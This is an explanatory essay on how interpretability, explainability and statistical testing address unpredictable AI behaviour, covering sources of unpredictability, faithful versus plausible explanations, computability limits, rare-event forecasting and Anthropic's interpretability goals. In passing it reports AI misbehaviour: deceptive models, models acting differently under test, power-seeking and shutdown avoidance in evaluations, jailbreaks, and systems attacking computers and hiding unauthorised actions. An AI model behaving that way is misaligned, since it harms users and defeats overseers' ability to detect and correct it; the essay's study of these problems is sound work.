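# Explainability and causal understanding as responses to unpredictable AI behaviour: what they can and cannot deliver

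## Unpredictable behaviour and the kinds of explanation offered for it

Modern AI systems are often unpredictable, meaning that even someone who knows a system's design and training, such as one of its developers, cannot say beforehand what it will output or do in a given situation. One response is to try to find out why the system behaves as it does. Interpretability research attempts this, often by studying the computation inside a trained model. Explainability is a looser term for almost any attempt to give people reasons for a system's outputs, though many researchers use the two terms interchangeably. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that every frontier lab, meaning every company at the leading edge of AI, now has a team whose job is to work out what its own AI is doing.

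### How a model comes to have rules that nobody wrote

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that AI systems are, in the words of his co-founder Chris Olah, "grown more than they are built". He contrasts them with a food delivery app, which lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote instructions for tipping.

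A neural network is a long arithmetic calculation. Numbers representing the input pass through successive layers of simple units. Each connection between two units has a weight, which sets how much the first unit's value contributes to the second. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the outputs are useless. To train the network, developers give it an example, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over an enormous number of examples.

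A chatbot's model goes through at least two stages of training, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. In post-training, developers reward the answers they like and penalise the ones they don't. Developers choose the model's architecture, the training data and the measure of error, and the model ends up with whatever rules happened to reduce that error. The measure only approximates what developers want, since predicting the next word is not the same as being accurate and helpful. The report lists this gap among the reasons developers struggle to predict what a model will do.

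Once training ends, the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input, so they change with every input. The output is the final result, such as a probability, a word or a steering command. The developer can print every weight and every activation. But a general-purpose model has billions or trillions of weights and spreads information across many units, so a single number rarely means anything by itself. Researchers often cannot trace how an input led to a particular output.

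### Four sources of unpredictability

A chatbot asked twice for a dinner recipe will probably give two different ones, because its output is sampled at random. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be picked. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that two small models gave a new answer on almost every run of the same prompt at a temperature of 0.7.

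A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which engineers asked one open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The replies differed because of rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result, and the order depended on how many other requests the server was handling. When the engineers fixed the order, all 1,000 replies were identical, though the model ran more slowly. Such differences can matter more in models that write out their reasoning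 before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes tiny rounding differences growing into different lines of reasoning and changing the model's accuracy.

Fixing the random draw does not help with unfamiliar inputs, such as thick fog for a self-driving car trained on clear days. Researchers call inputs like those in training or testing in-distribution, and inputs that differ from them systematically out-of-distribution. An average success rate is little help in predicting how a system will handle out-of-distribution inputs. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all score 62.5% overall. One fails mostly on winding roads, another fails mostly in fog, and two fail in no simple pattern. The differences between these systems would matter a great deal to a passenger heading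 into the mountains, even though their overall scores are the same.

Complexity alone can also make behaviour unpredictable. Suppose an email spam filter has a few million weights and no randomness. Its engineer can read out every weight and still not know which of tomorrow's messages will land in the junk folder. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, compares this to three bodies moving under each other's gravity. Physicists know the equations exactly but have no general formula for where the bodies will be, so they have to work through the motion step by step. The engineer can likewise find out what the filter does with one email by running the filter on it, but has no description of the filter that is short enough to keep in mind and also covers emails nobody has written yet.

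The remaining source of unpredictability is skill greater than the observer's. A weak chess player watching a strong program can be fairly confident about who will win but have no idea what the next move will be. Someone who could reliably predict the moves could play that well too. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that people want AI to produce things they could not produce themselves, so to some extent this unpredictability is part of what they want.

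Explanation mainly addresses unpredictability that comes from complexity or unfamiliar inputs. It cannot help anyone predict the outcome of a random draw. If a system is unpredictable because it is more skilled than the people observing it, how much explanation can help depends on what can be foreseen about such a system.

### One loan model, four kinds of explanation

A bank might train a model on its past loans, in which every applicant from the north side of town earned more than £30,000 and repaid, while every applicant from the south side earned less and defaulted. A rule based on income and a rule based on location would both fit these records perfectly.

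| Applicant | Income | Postcode | Income rule | Postcode rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past applicants, north side | Over £30,000 | North | Approve | Approve |
| Past applicants, south side | Under £30,000 | South | Decline | Decline |
| New applicant, a nurse | £45,000 | South | Approve | Decline |
| New applicant, a student | £12,000 | North | Decline | Approve |

Training rewards correct decisions, and both rules make the same ones, so nothing in the records favours either rule. Testing the model on past applicants held back from training doesn't help either. If the model has learned the postcode rule, the bank won't find out until the nurse applies, and then only if someone notices the error.

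With only two inputs, the bank doesn't need an explanation, because it could enter an imaginary nurse and see the model's output. Real models take many more inputs, and nobody knows beforehand which two to vary separately. A good explanation would show the bank which imaginary applicants to try.

One kind of explanation gives each input a score for its influence on the decision. For the bank's model, a sound method should give postcode a high score and income a score near zero. Some methods fit a second, simpler model to the first model's decisions and take the scores from that second model, but these scores can be badly wrong. A simple model that uses income alone would match every decision on past applicants, and the bank would wrongly conclude that its own model relies on income.

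An explanation can reproduce a model's decisions without describing how the model makes them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes what may be a real example. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict who will be arrested again. Because their model depended on race, they accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, and still produce decisions that a race-based model can imitate. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) points out that two such explanations of the same credit model can contradict each other, so the applicant still doesn't know how the model reached its decision.

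To give a causal account of the internal mechanism, researchers instead look inside the network for activations that track postcode and activations that track income, then overwrite them and watch the output. Deliberately changing an input or an internal value is called an intervention. If overwriting the postcode value turns the nurse's refusal into an approval, and overwriting the income value changes nothing, that is decent evidence about which rule the network follows. The result is a causal model, which is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. Researchers can use it to work out what an intervention would do. Finding the right activations in a large network is a research field in itself.

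If the bank replaces its small network with a language model, the model can read the application and write out a decision with reasons. These reasons are the model's own account of its decision, and may come before the answer, as a chain of thought, or after it. Part of the problem is that they are very easy to produce and read well even when they are misleading. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) reports cases in which a language model's written explanation hid the influence of social bias on its answer.

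Finally, the bank could replace the network with a model that people can read. Lenders have long used scorecards, which award points for things such as income and savings and approve anyone above a certain total. A scorecard can still award points for postcode, but anyone who reads it can see that it does. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use such models, and that they usually lose little or no accuracy where the data come in meaningful columns. A model with three short rules about age and past crimes predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a tool used in courts that takes more than 130 factors.

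Language is a harder case. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model whose predictions pass through a layer of human-readable concepts, alongside a channel for whatever the concepts miss. On average, it came within about 10% of the benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is better than most people would have expected, though the most capable systems are still not built this way.

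Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a claim of built-in interpretability should be tested like any other. Their example is attention, a component of language models that gives some words more weight than others. Some researchers treated those weights as a ready-made explanation until later experiments cast doubt on this.

### Faithful, plausible and useful

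An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. It is plausible if people find it convincing. It is useful if it helps someone with a task, such as deciding when to overrule the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats these as separate dimensions of quality that each need their own test, as the bank example illustrates.

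A shop assistant who earns £22,000 applies to a bank, which declines the application and gives low income as the reason. The assistant finds a job that pays £45,000, applies again and is refused again, because the bank's model does not use income. The explanation was plausible, but it did not reflect how the model reached its decision, so acting on it did not help the applicant.

If an explanation only had to be faithful, the bank could send the assistant a printout of every weight, activation and multiplication. The printout would be perfectly accurate, but nobody could read it.

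An explanation can be useful even if it is unfaithful, as an invented example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In a version adapted to the bank, the loan officer's screen shades part of the application form as "the reason" for each decision. It shades a sensible box chosen at random, such as savings, when the decision is right, and the page number when the decision is wrong. The shading has no connection with how the model reached its decision, but an officer who overrules every decision with a shaded page number will do very well, because nobody would accept a page number as a reason.

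If people make better decisions after seeing an explanation, that therefore does not prove that the explanation is faithful. Asking people whether an explanation seems right measures only its plausibility, because people who could already tell what the model was doing would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge mistakes it for the model's real reasoning and acts on it.

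Rudin argues that any separate explanation of a model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model itself. If the explanation is wrong a tenth of the time, the user cannot tell which tenth. Sarkar adds that people can absorb only so much, so explanations must leave out more as models grow. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable and propose measuring it by degrees, for particular tasks or regions of input. That standard seems more workable, but a high score on familiar inputs may not show how faithful an explanation is on the inputs that worry people most. In the bank example, the income explanation agrees with the model on every past applicant but fails on the new ones.

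### Explaining one decision and understanding the system

An explanation can cover a single output, as in "The model declined this nurse because of the postcode." It can also describe how the system behaves in general, as in "The model approves the north side, declines the south side and ignores income", which covers people who haven't applied yet. Explanations that people or software produce after an output or incident are mostly of the first type, and even a large collection of them may not show how the system behaves in general.

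Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the example of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Researchers found that sticking a paper label reading "phone" on an apple made CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label correctly identifies the influential part of the picture, but it doesn't explain why the label had more influence than the apple. Researchers who examined the model's internals found units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Kästner and Crook argue that this knowledge made it easy to predict what CLIP would do with other labelled objects, which ordinary reliability testing had not revealed.

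People can also predict a system's behaviour without understanding it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel, and argues that what matters is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, regardless of how it is later explained. It proposes training a second system on records of when the first succeeds and fails. The second system might learn that a car does badly in fog without learning why.

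The value of explanation as a response to unpredictability depends on three questions. Does understanding how a system works allow anyone to predict what it will do on new inputs? Do the explanations accurately describe the system's computation? Do they improve oversight? Oversight here means that people, or tools acting for them, detect and correct a system's errors or misconduct. A yes to one question doesn't guarantee a yes to the others. For example, the bank could have a completely accurate account of its model that its loan officers never read.

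## What can and cannot be foreseen about an AI system

Some writers think nobody will ever be able to predict what a sufficiently capable AI system will do. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay calling for limits on AI development, describes AI systems as "inherently unpredictable" and asks how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has tried to prove a claim of this kind. If nobody could predict anything about a smarter system, even an excellent explanation of how it works would not help anyone foresee what it will do.

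### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person.
2. That person could then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, no person is that smart, so the supposition must be false.

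He concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of such a system, even if they know its final goals.

The proof's weak point is its assumption that anyone who can predict a decision is smart enough to make it. A beginner with a copy of a strong chess program that involves no randomness can run the copy and announce its move before the original plays it. The beginner will predict every move correctly without getting any better at chess. The proof therefore covers only people who rely on their own judgement. This is a large exception, because developers have copies of their systems. But they can use a copy to predict only what the system will do in a situation they can already describe exactly.

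The proof also works only against someone who predicts every decision. A club player could correctly predict 39 of a program's 40 moves in every game, miss only the one that wins, and still be much weaker than the program, so there is no contradiction. The subtitle of the journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* does refer to predicting "all actions" of a smarter agent.

People can make many useful predictions about a system without knowing which decision it will make. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict, without being a grandmaster, that a properly written chess program will never move a bishop like a knight. A lot of what people want to know about AI systems is similar, such as whether a chatbot will ever explain how to make a nerve agent.

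Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible and that people can often foresee the overall outcome. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he says his concern is the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that a program for playing tic-tac-toe can be fully verified. He still concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. That would follow if safety required predicting every action, but he gives no reason in the proof to think it does.

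### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

The idea behind the proof is older and is called Vinge's principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write a story about a person with superhuman intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, states more carefully that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones without a machine's help.

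As a chess program gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win. The usual example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*. Even its programmers could not work out its moves in their heads.

*Vingean uncertainty*, another article on the subject, uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to explain how an observer can predict the result of a chess game without predicting the moves, even though the moves determine the result. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, the observer writes down how likely each legal move seems. RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. On any single turn, the observer has the same expectations of both players, but expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose it. If Deep Blue makes a strange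 move, it has probably found something the observer missed, whereas a strange move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The observer knows that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to winning positions, and the probabilities for each turn leave that out.

The same is true outside chess. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, imagines a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. A reader of the essay replied that a thermostat is similar. Nobody can tell when the heating will come on tomorrow without knowing the weather, but if the thermostat is set to 20°C, the room will probably be at about 20°C.

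To make this sort of prediction, an observer has to know the system's aim and that the system is capable enough to achieve it. Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because they had written it. Nobody writes a language model's aims in that way, so someone who expects a model to pursue the goal it was given is mostly relying on its past behaviour.

We can also know what outcome a system will reach and still know little about how it will get there. In chess this hardly matters, because a win counts the same however it is reached. But the friend might drive through red lights to reach the airport. Yampolskiy points out that there are many paths to any desirable result and that most of them have bad side effects. This seems a more serious worry than his proof, because it applies even when we predict the outcome correctly.

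### What computability theory rules out

Yampolskiy also appeals to theorems about computer programs in general. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* likewise argues from results by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing that sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is the most relevant result. It concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever prints the letter X. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide whether any given program has it, for all possible programs. "Never produces harmful output" is one such property.

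No checker can correctly label every program as safe or unsafe. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) shows why with an example. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that contains the checker and runs it on the program's own code. The program would produce something harmful if the verdict was "safe", and print a greeting and stop if the verdict was "unsafe", so the checker would be wrong either way.

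The theorem rules out a single checker for all programs, but not a checker for a particular program or for every program of some restricted type. Melo and colleagues note that an ordinary neural network carries out a fixed number of arithmetic operations and therefore always finishes. If a given network's input is L bits long, a computer could in principle always answer the question by running the network on all 2^L possible inputs and inspecting every output.

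Testing a language model on every possible prompt is infeasible in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1000, or 10^5000, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Even prompts of 16 tokens give 10^80 possibilities, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A cleverer method might avoid trying every input. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether an algorithm can tell if any input makes a network give a certain output. They considered a simple form of the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. For idealised transformers that accept inputs of any length, they proved that no algorithm can always answer this question. Such an algorithm does exist if the input has a maximum length, or if the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. But the problem can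 still be extremely hard, and for the fixed-bit case they call a fully general method "practically intractable". These results concern the worst possible networks, which may be much harder to analyse than the ones developers train. They also don't rule out methods that sometimes fail to reach an answer.

An AI agent runs a model repeatedly, feeding the results of each step into the next. In an earlier version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues warn that this loop may never end, even though each run of the model does. They propose capping the number of steps.

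Theorists disagree about how far these results reach. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral or staying contained. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) takes the opposite side in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper accepts that a computer could in principle check one fixed, finite system, but argues that no algorithm can determine, for every system that can rewrite itself, whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after its next change.

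That result follows from Rice's theorem and has the same limitation, since it covers all possible self-modifying systems at once. A developer who controls which changes a system can make could recheck each version, or allow only changes that come with a proof. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality. That is probably right, but losing some generality is a much smaller problem than being unable to verify anything.

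### Complicated systems with simple patterns

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut for predicting its later states. To find its state after a million steps, someone has to work through all million.

This matters little for a language model answering one known prompt, because running the model takes seconds. But developers also want a short description that covers inputs they haven't seen, and an irreducible process may not have one.

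In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (August 2024), Wolfram is pessimistic about finding understandable descriptions of how trained systems work. He trained very simple systems by making random changes and keeping the ones that helped, then drew pictures of what happened inside. The systems did their tasks in ways that looked complicated and followed no obvious plan. He compares this to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is which stones were there. Wolfram thinks a system has to give up some computational power if people are to understand it in advance.

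His evidence comes from toy systems, and he expects, but has not proved, that their workings are irreducible. But he says irreducible systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", where simple laws hold, though those laws may not concern anything people care about. Interpretability researchers could reasonably describe their work as a search for useful pockets.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such pockets in cellular automata. The kind they studied is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, that all update together. Each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Those three values can occur in eight combinations, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Some produce patterns that look random.

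Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and gave each block a single value, which discarded detail. They then looked for a rule that governed the blocks. Running the original automaton and then converting the result to blocks had to give exactly the same answer as converting the starting row to blocks and then running the new rule. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata.

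Rule 146, for example, produces a seemingly random pattern. We can divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block solid if all three cells are 1. Three steps later, a block is solid only if it and both of its neighbours were solid before. If nine solid blocks sit side by side between blocks that are not solid, the stretch loses one block from each end every three steps and is gone after 15 steps. Anyone can work this out on paper without tracking the individual cells.

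However, nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. As far as Israeli and Goldenfeld knew, rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules with such a proof, and the simple coarse description they found for it is trivial. It shows only that the sequence 01010 can be present at the start but never appears later. But people often want a guarantee that an AI system will never produce a particular pattern, so even a very coarse description might be valuable if it captured the right thing. Cellular automata can't settle whether large neural networks have coarse descriptions of that kind.

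### What a clean test record proves

Developers don't need a description of a system in order to test it. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of queries, and testers draw n queries at random and see no failures. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is the solution to:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound because, if the true failure rate were any higher, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

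| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number of failures may be zero. But *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models handle billions a day. Three thousand failures a day would be tolerable if they were bad recipes, but not if they were working instructions for a nerve agent.

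The bound also depends on the test queries being a random sample of the queries the system will meet in use. The calculation no longer applies if users start doing something new, if attackers search for prompts that cause failures, or if the model can recognise tests and behaves differently in them. The bound also assumes that the testers notice every failure, which gets harder as the system's work becomes more difficult to check.

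### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Testers can learn more from a small sample by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. Suppose a chatbot refuses two dangerous requests. If testers sent each request 10,000 times, one might get a harmful answer 50 times and the other never. A single test of each would make them look equally safe.

Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, and their method forecasts how high this will go as the number of queries grows. They estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in a small test set and convert it into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

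log(1/n) = a × score + b

Here, one in n queries reaches the score on average, and a and b come from the fit. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst query in 10,000 or 90,000. The mathematics comes from extreme value theory, which hydrologists also use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

The researchers tested this on several Claude models from 2024, with queries designed to elicit instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far less accurate.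 The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. An underestimate could persuade a developer to release an unsafe system.

Small risks add up even when no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, again more accurately than the simpler model did.

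They also forecast whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job, and gave the model multiple-choice questions under each. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. Forecasts are most needed when no prompt in the test set has made the bad choice the likelier one, and in those cases the error was 14 points. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what it would do with real power.

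These forecasts don't require knowing why a model misbehaves. But the largest deployments in the experiments were only about 1,000 times the size of the test sets. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, though this would be too expensive to check. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, so the experiments don't show what happens when the type of query changes.

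Newer methods could improve the estimates used in such forecasts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that searches for rare outputs using a trained model's activations, partly because text is made of separate tokens and is hard to vary gradually. The method draws on interpretability research, which has found that shifting a model's activations in particular directions can often change its behaviour.

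All these methods need someone to specify the behaviour in advance. This is easy for a known risk such as chemical weapons, but impossible for a problem nobody has imagined. Emergent misalignment was one such problem, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit unexpectedly made it behave badly in general.

### Conditions that nobody has tested

If the bank from earlier tested its loan model on a million past applicants and found every decision correct, the 3/n bound would put the failure rate for people like them below 3 in a million. Neither the bound nor a forecast based on the same applicants would cover the nurse from the south side, because the sample contained nobody from there with a high income.

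Someone who knew that the model used postcode and ignored income could have warned the bank about cases like the nurse's before any arose. Understanding how more capable systems work might let developers make similar predictions about them, for instance that a model's refusals won't depend on the language of the request, or that an agent will behave the same way with real money as it did in a simulation. Test results can support such a prediction only if the tests covered those conditions. An account of the mechanism might support it without such tests, provided that the mechanism researchers found on familiar inputs also operates on unfamiliar ones.

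## The argument for putting understanding first, and the objections

Some researchers think developers should understand how AI systems work before they build any that could do serious harm. Amodei made the best-known case for this in his April 2025 essay. He wants people to understand the inner workings of AI before it reaches "an overwhelming level of power", and he thinks that once AI systems are central to the economy and national security, it is "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

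### Amodei's argument

Amodei doesn't set out his argument step by step, but it rests on four claims:

1. People can't foresee what AI systems will do because they can't see how the systems work.
2. Someone who knows what causes a system's behaviour can predict it in situations that tests have not reached.
3. Researchers can gain this knowledge before AI becomes too powerful.
4. The people who oversee AI systems can use this knowledge to find and correct problems.

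Amodei's main example is deception. Developers can question a model and watch how it behaves, but a deceptive model would try to give the right answers. He compares questioning the model to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which might occasionally work but is unreliable. He makes a similar point about jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. At present, the only way to discover a jailbreak is to try it. If developers could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

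The first claim is too strong as it stands, because randomness and superior skill also make systems unpredictable. But Amodei only needs it to hold for the behaviour that worries him, such as lying to users or seeking power, where it is much more plausible.

He hopes for an "MRI for AI". Developers would scan a new model for a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie and vulnerability to jailbreaks. They would then use training to correct what they found and scan the model again to see whether it had worked, much as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment.

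As evidence that this is achievable, Amodei describes work with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into many rarely active components called features, which people can try to label. Anthropic used them to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. It also traced how some features trigger others. For example, if someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which helps to produce the answer "Austin". But Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them.

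Amodei said he would bet strongly that the scan would exist within five to ten years, so between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the scan would arrive three to nine years after the systems it was supposed to check.

He therefore described interpretability as being in a race with AI itself. To help it win, he asked more researchers to join the field and governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices. He also supported controls on chip exports to China, partly because a lead of one or two years would give American developers time they could use for interpretability. Anthropic itself set a goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

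### What became of the 2027 goal

The goal is missing from the October 2026 version of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of some of the company's most important safety goals. The roadmap once included a broader alignment goal of making sure that Claude models follow a published statement of principles. Anthropic had planned to meet that goal by 1 October 2026, but has retired it "in its current form" while the company considers which alignment goals work best.

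Anthropic is still pursuing interpretability. It says the methods have become an important part of how it checks whether models are aligned, and that all its recent system cards (its published reports on new models) include evidence from them. This is real progress since April 2025, but not the progress the goal described. A tool could contribute to every report and still miss most problems, and the roadmap gives no estimate of how many the tools catch.

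Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding how neural networks work. Over the past year, it has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

One reason is that there is now more to investigate. In April 2025, Amodei wrote that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in truly real-world situations. Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have since attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things, and interpretability is an obvious place to look.

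Amodei has changed his mind about how to gain time. In 2025 he called the progress of AI "inexorable" and concentrated on speeding up interpretability. By September 2026 he was arguing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He still opposes a complete pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it, but also on how carefully developers train it and whether they are willing to hold it back. If researchers can't gain the knowledge they need in time at the current pace, slowing down follows naturally for anyone who accepts the rest of the argument.

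### Does explaining something let anyone predict it?

Amodei largely assumes that people who understand a system can predict what it will do. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether understanding brings that ability.

Carl Hempel thought that an explanation and a prediction were the same argument, used at different times. His example was a car radiator that cracks on a cold night. The explanation combines facts about the situation, such as that the radiator was full of water, the cap was tight and the temperature fell below freezing, with general laws, such as the law that water expands when it freezes. Together they imply that the radiator will crack, so anyone who had known all this the evening before could have predicted it. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Hempel and Paul Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who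 had it in time could have used it to predict the event.

This is a demanding standard for AI. An engineer might explain why an agent deleted a customer's files by pointing to an ambiguous instruction. If the engineer would not have predicted the deletion after reading that instruction, the explanation is incomplete.

Michael Scriven replied in *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory* (1959) that good explanations often fail this test. Suppose a flood kills most of the animals in a valley, and only those that can swim survive. A biologist can explain why they survived, but nobody could have predicted it, because nobody knew there would be a flood.

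Scriven also discussed paresis, a brain disease that occurs only in people with untreated syphilis. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by pointing to the syphilis. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so a doctor who predicted it for all of them would usually be wrong. Hempel answered that the syphilis doesn't fully explain the paresis, since it leaves open why this patient became ill and others did not. That seems right, but such partial explanations are common, and the engineer's remark about the ambiguous instruction may be one. If thousands of agents receive equally ambiguous instructions and delete nothing, the explanation does very little to help the next customer predict a deletion.

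It is also possible to predict something without explaining it. When a barometer's reading falls sharply, a storm is probably coming, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm. A fall in air pressure causes both, so forcing the needle back up won't prevent the storm.

The best reason to think that Amodei is right about the value of knowing causes is that this knowledge sometimes lets people predict when a pattern will break, which they can't do from a record of past successes alone. The barometer, for example, is a good forecasting tool as long as it stays where it is. If someone drives it up a mountain, the reading will fall because air pressure drops with altitude, and the forecast of a storm will be wrong. A person who knows only that low readings come before storms has no reason to expect this mistake, but a person who knows what the barometer measures can anticipate it and correct for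 the altitude.

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives an account of explanation that suits this purpose better than Hempel's. Woodward holds that an explanation should answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The fall in air pressure explains the storm, while the position of the barometer needle does not, because changing the pressure would have changed the weather and moving the needle would not. In the bank's case, someone who knows that the model uses postcode and ignores income can predict that a rejected applicant would still be rejected if their salary doubled, but would be approved if they moved across town.

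Such answers hold only within limits. A spring stretches twice as far under twice the weight, so one measurement is enough to work out how far it will stretch under many other weights. Too much weight, though, stretches the spring permanently, and the rule stops working. Woodward still counts the rule as explanatory because it correctly describes what happens across a range of changes.

Amodei's argument does not need Hempel's version, in which understanding a chatbot would mean being able to forecast what it will say on a given day. That would require knowing what its users will type, which nobody knows, just as nobody knew about the flood. Developers can still do a lot with conditional predictions, for example that the chatbot will drop its safety rules if a user claims to be a doctor. They can fix that problem without knowing whether any user will make the claim.

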